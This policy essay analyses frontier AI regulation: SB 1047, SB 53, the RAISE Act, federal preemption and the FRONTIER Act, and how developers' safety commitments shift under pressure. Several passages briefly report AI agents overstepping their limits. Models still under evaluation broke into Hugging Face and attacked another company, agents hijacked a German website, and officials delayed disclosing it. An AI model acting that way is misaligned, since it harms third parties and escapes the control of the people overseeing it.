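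After going through the bill clause by clause, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee in July that it didn't support the current text but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted the law to make companies publish a safety protocol, let them decide its contents, and punish them for dishonesty. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal.

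| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No new agency for frontier models | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
| Companies decide what their protocols contain | Companies write them, but must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Companies decide most of the content |
| A poor protocol counts against the company after a catastrophe | Yes | No such clause |
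| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No duty on cloud providers to check large customers | A duty to check them | No such duty |
| Whistleblower protection for direct employees only | Protection for contractors too | Protection for employees who handle critical safety risks |

By August, legislators had made many of these changes but not all. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain, and that it thought the compliance burden was manageable for a company like itself. It still worried about how the state would regulate auditors and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred.

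OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better in principle but disagreed about whether to wait for them. Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, and so far it has been right. Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law when OpenAI appealed to it two years later.

SB 53 gave Anthropic most of what it had asked for in 2024, but without the liability clause. Anthropic had warned Newsom that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. SB 53's fines only partly address that concern, because a company with a weak framework has few commitments to break. The resemblance between the bill and Anthropic's requests doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter shaped SB 53. Newsom's expert group also recommended disclosure, and legislators needed a bill he would sign.

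### Objections from Google, Meta and investors

Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). Meta complained that the bill required companies to meet "standards that don’t exist" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Meta's objection had some merit, since Anthropic also thought the science was too young for detailed rules.

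Meta also argued that developers would stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download and change, if they could be held responsible for whatever other people did with them. The bill partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. But developers also had to take reasonable care that modified copies wouldn't cause critical harm, which is difficult once the weights are public. Meta released its best models as open models at the time, so the bill would probably have burdened Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

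The startup investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that vague wording could "kill California tech". Their letter claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this, and The Markup traces the claim to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing. Wiener also pointed out that the bill covered only very expensive models, which few startups train. Opponents replied that startups build on free models from larger companies and would suffer if those disappeared. Fortune (2024) also counted the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the critics. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, favored a veto.

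Elon Musk was the main exception among the heads of AI companies, backing the bill on X, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The bill would have applied to his company xAI once xAI trained a model of that size.

### What Newsom rejected

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, when a small specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where a model was used, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted a law based on better evidence about where AI was heading.

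He did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and rejected the view that the state had no role in national security risks from AI.

A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out large models and large companies, so his objection to size thresholds can't have been decisive by itself. He may have minded them less when the duties were lighter, or the expert group may have given him the evidence he wanted. Industry pressure could also have mattered, but we can't tell how much from the veto message.

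### Can a signature in Brussels satisfy Sacramento?

While legislators were working on SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, which didn't mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to tests with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute.

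Under this proposal OpenAI could have complied with a California law without doing anything new. On a literal reading of the letter, signing was enough, even if the company then broke its word. But Lehane reasonably pointed out that federal agencies can run tests that a state can't, because some tests require secret information.

Ten days later, New York state senator Gounardes (2025) and Assemblymember Alex Bores drew the opposite conclusion from the same signatures. They argued in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* that companies that had voluntarily signed the European code could hardly call New York's RAISE Act unworkable.

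On September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill. Anthropic said the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety and disclosure. It also wanted later laws to require more detail about tests and to let regulators update the rules. Providing more detail about tests would be a small burden for Anthropic, because it already publishes long reports on its models. Letting regulators update the rules is a bigger concession, since in 2024 Anthropic had objected to giving a new state agency broad power to set standards.

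### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than SB 53. It barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The AI Alliance (2025) warned that it would undermine New York as a center of AI innovation. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in the state that year, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

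Governor Hochul then brought the bill close to California's. When she signed it in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and called for a federal law, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Although OpenAI expressed support, its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a super PAC that attacked Bores over the bill. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California.

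OpenAI says it also supported Illinois's SB 315 and independent audits in a pending Massachusetts bill. The Illinois law is a better test of OpenAI's attitude than the amended New York law because it will require the company to hire an outside auditor every year.

### OpenAI's call to Congress

In June 2026 OpenAI still opposed one kind of binding rule, a requirement that developers get government approval before releasing a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to argue against it in Washington, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing instead.

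After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on September 9, went further and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. It said that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The rules would depend on what a model can do, and would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports. Developers would also have to monitor models for behavior that violates human instructions, and promptly notify any organization whose security a model had breached.

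Lehane wanted states to keep passing laws until Congress acted. Congress could later adopt those laws nationally, an approach he called "reverse federalism". He endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not backed some of them before. He attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. He also said OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards to supplement federal law, not replace it.

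Some coverage made the proposal sound stricter than it was. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed a compulsory safety evaluation before deployment among OpenAI's demands. In his post, Lehane described such an evaluation only as something OpenAI itself does before making a model widely available to staff, and he did not ask for the government approval that Altman had opposed in June.

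Anthropic similarly prefers federal rules, accepts state laws in the meantime, and wants outsiders to check what developers do. In its 2024 letter, it put more weight on liability, which it thought would make companies look for effective precautions on their own. Lehane's post doesn't propose that companies pay for catastrophes their models help cause.

It is harder to tell what Google, Meta and xAI want from Congress. All three signed the voluntary White House accord. Google signed the whole EU code, xAI signed part of it and Meta signed none of it, but a company can object to a European code and still accept an American statute. Google's and Meta's 2024 letters are even weaker evidence, because OpenAI's position has changed a great deal in the two years since, and theirs may have too.

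### Did OpenAI learn something new?

Lehane's explanation is that the risk has grown. OpenAI's requests fit it fairly well, because they deal with what went wrong in July, when models still under evaluation attacked another company. The duty to notify is particularly telling, because a company that only wanted to write its existing practice into law would have had no reason to include it. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring, and company officials knew for weeks without disclosing it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Under the rule OpenAI now wants, it would probably have had to tell the site's owner.

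But a company gives up little by asking for a duty that no legislature has yet imposed, and the request also helped OpenAI answer criticism of its secrecy. OpenAI's support would be stronger evidence if it continued after legislators had added large fines and short deadlines.

Another, less generous explanation that fits most of OpenAI's requests is that it wants a standard it already meets. In his post, Lehane says OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring and isolated its research systems more strictly. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that such measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring the same measures could therefore cost its rivals more than it costs OpenAI.

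The four California bills are only weak evidence either way. SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require OpenAI to hire an auditor. AB 1864 applies to companies that make synthetic DNA or the machines that produce it. SB 1119 imposes real duties on OpenAI, including age checks and independent audits for chatbots that children use as companions, although Lehane says the bill builds on protections ChatGPT already has.

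OpenAI also gave up little by endorsing the bills when it did. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of Lehane's post or the day before. As with SB 53, OpenAI could gain some goodwill by praising laws it had little chance of stopping. The appeal to Congress is different, because no federal law was certain in September.

### The capture argument

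Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that their rules serve the industry instead of the public. Critics make two versions of the capture argument about frontier AI, and evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

In the first version, large developers ask for strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August proposals could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. In 2025, OpenAI had used the same reasoning against state rules, telling Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but young ones often can't.

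Lehane replies that the rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to startups. He also argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading companies now largely write their own rules.

The exemption addresses much of the criticism, but not all. Suppose monitoring costs $50 million a year for a company of any size, and the law applies above $500 million in revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing. A company with $50 billion would pay 0.1% of its revenue, but one that had just crossed the threshold would pay 10%. The rules would therefore mainly protect OpenAI from companies big enough to become serious competitors. The difference would be smaller if monitoring costs rose with the number of models a company trains, which seems likely because OpenAI says its safeguards use a lot of computing power. Kimura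 himself thinks the rules could protect OpenAI from competition and still be necessary.

In the second version, the industry uses its influence to get weak rules. The San Francisco Public Press calls SB 53 California's "industry-preferred law" and argues that lobbyists who failed to get one national standard got nearly the same thing from aligned state laws. New York's bill supports this reading, since it was weakened and the companies that publicly supported the weaker version had little new to do under it.

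However, SB 53 demands so little that it's hard to argue it keeps competitors out, especially for someone who thinks it is too weak to change what OpenAI does. That argument fits OpenAI's requests of August and September 2026 better, because those would require companies to do expensive work. A wish for weak rules doesn't easily explain Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047, which would have exposed the company to audits, liability and court orders. Anthropic may have wanted to bind its rivals or been worried about the danger. It thought competition was pushing companies toward carelessness, so it probably didn't see much difference between the two motives.

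### A share sale and a single rulebook

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Lehane wrote his post. Investors might prefer a company that regulators trust, especially after a summer of security failures. But an offering also gives a company a reason to avoid new costs and delays. The planned offerings can't explain why Anthropic supported regulation in 2024. It is also difficult to tell whether OpenAI changed its position because of the offering, the incidents or the stronger models, since all three came at about the same time.

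Private lobbying is some evidence that a company cares about more than its reputation. IAPP reported that OpenAI was pressing Congress privately as well as publicly while Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated a safety bill. But OpenAI may have asked for weaker terms in private than in public.

OpenAI has consistently wanted one national rule. It asked for federal regulation when it opposed SB 1047, when it wrote to Newsom in 2025, and again in September 2026. Its attitude to state laws in the meantime has changed. In 2024 it wanted California to leave frontier safety to the federal government, but by 2026 it was encouraging states to "raise the bar".

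OpenAI may still have the same motive despite that reversal. If several states pass similar laws, Congress has a model to copy and a reason to replace them. OpenAI could therefore support state laws because it thinks they make people safer, or because it expects them to lead to a single federal law that overrides them. Its response to a federal bill that added strict national duties and let states go further would help show which reason matters more. A company mainly worried about safety should support the bill, while one that mainly wants a single set of rules should try to stop states from adding their own.

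## How does the dispute over federal and state law affect what companies accept?

On November 19, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, outlined a federal bill that would put strict national duties on frontier developers and still let states go further. She had spent much of the year working with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a different deal, in which developers would accept audits and incident reporting and Congress would exempt them from state rules on the same subjects.

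Whether a developer should want that bargain depends on what it expects to happen without one. Suppose it expects state laws to cost it 60 over the next few years, while a federal law with audits would cost 40. If the federal law replaces the state laws, the developer saves 20. If the developer expects White House pressure to make states drop enough laws to cut their cost to 30, it should oppose the same federal bill. If Congress passes the federal law but leaves in place stricter state rules that cost 30, the developer pays 70, which is 10 more than it would pay with no deal.

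The existing laws in California, New York and Illinois add little burden for the leading developers, because they mostly require what those companies already do. So a developer that accepts federal audits in return for preemption mainly gets protection from laws that states haven't passed yet.

### A ceiling for nothing

In 2025 House Republicans tried to secure that protection by putting a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill, without any federal safety duties to replace them. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze. The filibuster was not the reason it failed, since the bill needed only a simple majority.

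Obernolte later called the freeze a "messaging amendment" that he never expected to get out of committee, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. He said its supporters wanted the federal government to go first and define where states could regulate. He also said that anything substantive would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore Democratic support.

The same year, Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), contained an early version of the exchange. It combined transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. But in November President Trump and House Republican leaders again tried to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections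 for Three Years* (2026).

### The administration turns to the states

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to federal broadband program money left for purposes other than building networks.

Two months later the administration intervened against a Republican bill. Utah's HB 286, by state representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and put the heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, much as in California. The bill would also have required a child protection plan for popular chatbots and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

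A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A second law so similar to California's would have added little to developers' costs, so the administration may have worried less about those costs than about other Republican states copying the bill.

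The victory may be temporary, because Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It also said states should not penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, but could keep enforcing general child-protection laws. Unlike the 2025 freeze, this proposal would at least replace state law with some federal standard.

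### Three years in return for audits

Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an audit every six months, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations would conduct the audits. In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI.

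Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the duties appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. He lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the labor federation AFL-CIO among its critics. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

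Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, warned in a letter that the industry would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court. Their concern was reasonable, because the line between development and use is hard to draw. A law against chatbots that encourage self-harm regulates a product in use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. The company could then argue that the law regulates development.

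The three-year limit on the freeze would benefit the public by giving developers a reason to behave well before Congress decided whether to renew it.

### The FTC and Colorado

The administration continued to look for a way to preempt state AI laws without Congress. In July, the FTC sought comment on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Preemption is implied when a state law conflicts with federal law but Congress has not expressly displaced the state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

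Colorado's 2024 act mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risk. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies on notices to the public and, in EPIC's view, drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change. But Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, and the legislature had already postponed its start, so Colorado might have weakened the act anyway.

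### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into separate bills and introduced the one on frontier safety, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three levels of coverage. Its financial tests count a company and its affiliates together over the previous 36 months.

| Level | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
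| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organization |

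California's threshold is based only on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that spends billions before it sells much can avoid most of the state's duties. The federal bill would cover that laboratory. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could only raise the federal thresholds, not lower them, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power, those models could fall outside the bill.

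Unlike California's law, the federal bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, within 180 days of enactment. A developer that broke its framework could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation. In the earlier example, a company gained $300 million in revenue by releasing a model three months before its promised safeguard was ready, and risked at most $3 million in state fines. The federal fine for 90 days of the same conduct could reach $90 million, which is still less than the revenue but no longer trivial. A court could also order the company to comply.

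The yearly audit of a large developer checks whether it followed its own framework, while the assessment of a very large developer covers whether its precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. That standard may permit a lot of danger. On a simple reading, a model worth $100 billion to society could carry a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion.

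The verification organization must report at least every six months. The Under Secretary receives each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't have it toned down first. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the organization then gives its opinion of that response. The bill doesn't expressly punish a developer for rejecting a recommendation, although the Under Secretary's rules might require corrective action in some circumstances. An organization can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

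Probably no one can do these assessments well yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the audits and risk evaluations in a proposed federal framework depend on methods that don't exist. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write licensing rules and gives very large developers a year after the first suitable organization receives its license.

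Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face that fell outside California's act. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations, but a state's suit would have to wait if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations.

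### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process works as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer can request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.
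3. After a written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. This power is much stronger than any in the three state frontier laws, but companies would gain some protection in return, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that fears an improvised order from the White House might prefer a procedure with deadlines and a judge.

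### Section 9(b)

In exchange, section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The word "new" could still lead to a lawsuit, because all three laws would predate the federal act.

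The bill's limit on state law is narrower than in the June version but has no expiry date. States could keep their rules on children, privacy, government purchasing and the use of AI, along with general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as those California is using to sue OpenAI. Public Knowledge came to support the bill because the limit was narrowed, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

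Section 9 has two gaps. First, it does not delay preemption, while developers would have at least a year to publish a framework. Read literally, it would end the states' rules on the day the president signed, long before the federal duties applied. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute raised this problem in a statement archived by Capitol Releases and asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements are ready. Second, the ban on state incident reporting protects any AI developer, not just those that the federal reporting duty covers. A state might therefore be unable to ask for reports from a company that has no duty to report to Washington either.

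### Trahan's floor

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's party then won both chambers, and she released her outline 16 days after the election. It calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override less protective state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that she had not published the full text.

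The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Obernolte seems not to have rejected them publicly, but a federal floor conflicts with his view that Congress should define a federal area and keep states out of it.

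Bargaining may explain the timing. Trahan needed Republican votes in the old House and accepted a ceiling to get them, but she will need fewer in the new one. She may also have been responding to consumer groups, which had asked for a floor since at least 2025, or the summer's AI incidents may have persuaded her that states should be free to act quickly. Obernolte's support would still help, since Trahan's bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature.

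### One state audit under four proposals

Suppose a state requires every large developer to have its safeguards audited every three months, by an auditor the state picks.

| Federal proposal | What happens to the state audit | What federal law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze of 2025 | Blocked for ten years | No audit |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years where it covers how companies build models; the part on released models might survive | An audit every six months |
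| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocked with no end date | An assessment at least every six months for very large developers, and a yearly compliance audit |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Survives if it is more protective | A federal minimum, with details to come |

If each audit costs $5 million, a very large developer would pay $10 million a year for the two federal assessments in the FRONTIER Act. Under a floor, it would also pay for four state audits, bringing the total to $30 million, or $20 million if regulators accepted two of the state audits as the federal ones. These are small sums for a company with billions in revenue. Delay could matter more, if the state didn't let the company release a model until the auditor had finished.

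"More protective" is also hard to apply. If the state audited every three months but only checked whether companies followed their own frameworks, its audits would be more frequent than the federal assessments but less thorough. Courts would probably have to decide which is more protective, and a developer could not be sure in advance how they would rule.

### One national rule or many?

The best argument for a ceiling is that a frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country. A floor therefore lets the strictest state decide how the model is built for everyone, including people who can't vote there. OpenAI's points about secret information and scarce experts also favor a national regulator.

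Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, emphasizes conflicts between state laws. He says some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also thinks inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue based on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

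These arguments are stronger against state AI laws in general than against the frontier laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and some of them may well conflict. But one safety framework could probably satisfy the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and small businesses don't train models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The CCIA count is almost no use for estimating what displacing just those three laws would save.

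Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the federal bills provide some evidence for this, since their sponsors borrowed heavily from state laws. States can also act sooner than Congress. In September, eleven of the bills from the Obernolte–Trahan package had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the House floor. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI". That objection applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's ceiling, which is permanent.

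Comparing states has the same weakness as comparing Britain with the EU, because if Illinois makes developers improve a model, people in Indiana get the improved model too. States can still find out whether an audit is practical and what it costs. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which is close to what section 9(b) covers. His disagreement with Obernolte may be more about what states should do until there is a working federal law.

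Alan Butler of EPIC suggests a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections nationally and courts would resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules. Developers would then have much less reason to fear stricter state laws, but also less reason to accept the federal law.

### What can an executive order do without Congress?

A president can't cancel a state law, but can order federal lawyers to sue the state and can attach conditions to federal grants where Congress has left room for them. A court can block the law only if it finds a conflict with the Constitution or with valid federal law, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that preemption will take bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

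The administration can argue that the Constitution itself stops states from burdening interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California keep a law on how farmers house pigs, even though most affected farms were in other states.

The administration has had more success warning states than winning in court. Utah's bill died after a letter, and Colorado changed its law while the suits were pending. But New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws after the executive order, California added two laws on AI auditors, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law over CCIA's objections. Warnings probably work best on legislators from the president's own party, though Fiefia's primary win suggests that even they can sometimes defy him safely.

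### Does preemption weaken the threat from the states?

If a state law would cost a developer 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, its expected cost is 50. If the developer also sees a 40% chance that Congress or a court will block the law before it costs anything, the expected cost falls to 30, and the developer should spend less on trying to prevent it. A company can also tell state legislators to wait because Congress is about to act. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2024, when it said California should leave frontier safety to federal agencies.

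But a weaker threat from the states also makes a federal deal less attractive to developers. If the White House could deter every state legislature from acting, companies would have little reason to accept audits, emergency orders and daily fines from Congress. The executive order and Obernolte's bill therefore partly conflicted, although both aimed at a single national standard. Developers have the strongest reason to accept federal duties when they think states will act and Congress can still stop the states.

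Preemption may encourage states to legislate sooner, because an existing state law can become the model for the federal one. Illinois legislators had passed their audit requirement shortly before the June draft, which also included audits. That timing doesn't show that either group influenced the other, and nobody seems to have measured whether states have sped up for this reason.

For now, developers can't count on Congress for relief from state laws. At a panel on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. H.R. 9925 will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first, and New York's law takes effect on January 1.

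## Do companies tighten their own rules when lawmakers press them?

If frontier developers limit themselves mainly to avoid a law, they should promise more when a law becomes more likely and loosen their commitments when the threat fades. Federal pressure on them rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and rose again in the second half of 2026, so their commitments can be compared across several shifts. The comparison is rough because events that alarm senators usually also alarm the companies' engineers, customers and investors.

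### The summer of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute soon published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft went to the White House, and on May 16 Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Seven companies made their commitments to the Biden administration on July 21, about nine weeks after the hearing. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September, and OpenAI published one in December.

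The pressure came first, as the theory predicts. But no bill on frontier models was close to passing, and at the hearing Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. His proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to forestall regulation, though licensing might have suited a company that expected to get a license. The White House, which was preparing its executive order, posed a more believable threat of regulation.

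Some companies were also already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI had brought in dozens of outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release, so its promise in July to let outsiders attack its models required almost no change. The White House may have had more effect on companies that weren't already using outside testers.

GPT-4 itself is the main rival explanation, because it showed both legislators and developers that the technology had become powerful. A useful comparison would be a company that saw the new models but had little to fear from Washington. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, comes closest. As of mid-2026, it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. We would expect this if pressure from Washington mattered, but Mistral also had less capable models and a much smaller staff.

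### When the federal threat faded

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. A few days later he ordered officials to write an AI action plan and revise the rules on how agencies buy and use AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). The plan, released in July, called for removing "onerous regulations", according to a later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In December he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

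Over the same period, some developers loosened their frameworks. OpenAI added its exception for cases where rivals are careless in April 2025. Anthropic narrowed its security standard that May and dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. Each change came after the threat of federal legislation had faded, as one would expect if the companies had made their promises to forestall a law.

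This explanation has at least three problems. One is that competition may also have driven the changes. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. OpenAI's new exception and Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge both concern rivals that take fewer precautions. The competition was real, although a company would probably give that reason even if it was really responding to the change of government.

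Another problem is that only the threat of federal regulation had faded. EU obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. When Anthropic dropped its pledge 54 days later, it faced more legal requirements than it had under Biden.

The delay is also hard to explain if fear of Congress had kept Anthropic's pledge in place, because the company then had little reason to wait 13 months after the change of government. The growing burden of the promise may explain the timing better. A promise to pause demands little of a company while its models are far below the danger threshold, but much more as they approach it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to apply that standard to a model. Such burdens would tempt a company to retreat whether or not legislators were paying attention.

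The companies were more careful with promises that the new laws covered. California requires a large developer to publish a framework and summarize its risk assessments, but not to pause. Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports in the same revision that ended its pause pledge. So the laws may have kept companies disclosing information while they relaxed commitments that no statute required. There are too few revisions to treat this as more than a plausible pattern.

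### Pressure to loosen

Officials sometimes press companies to loosen their rules. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei defended the refusal in a public statement on February 26. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of military work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Within days, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar limits.

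This was stronger pressure than a Senate hearing because the government could carry out its threat immediately, and did. Anthropic still kept both limits. It may have done so because it believed the danger was real, because it wanted to keep employees and private customers who approved of its stance, or both.

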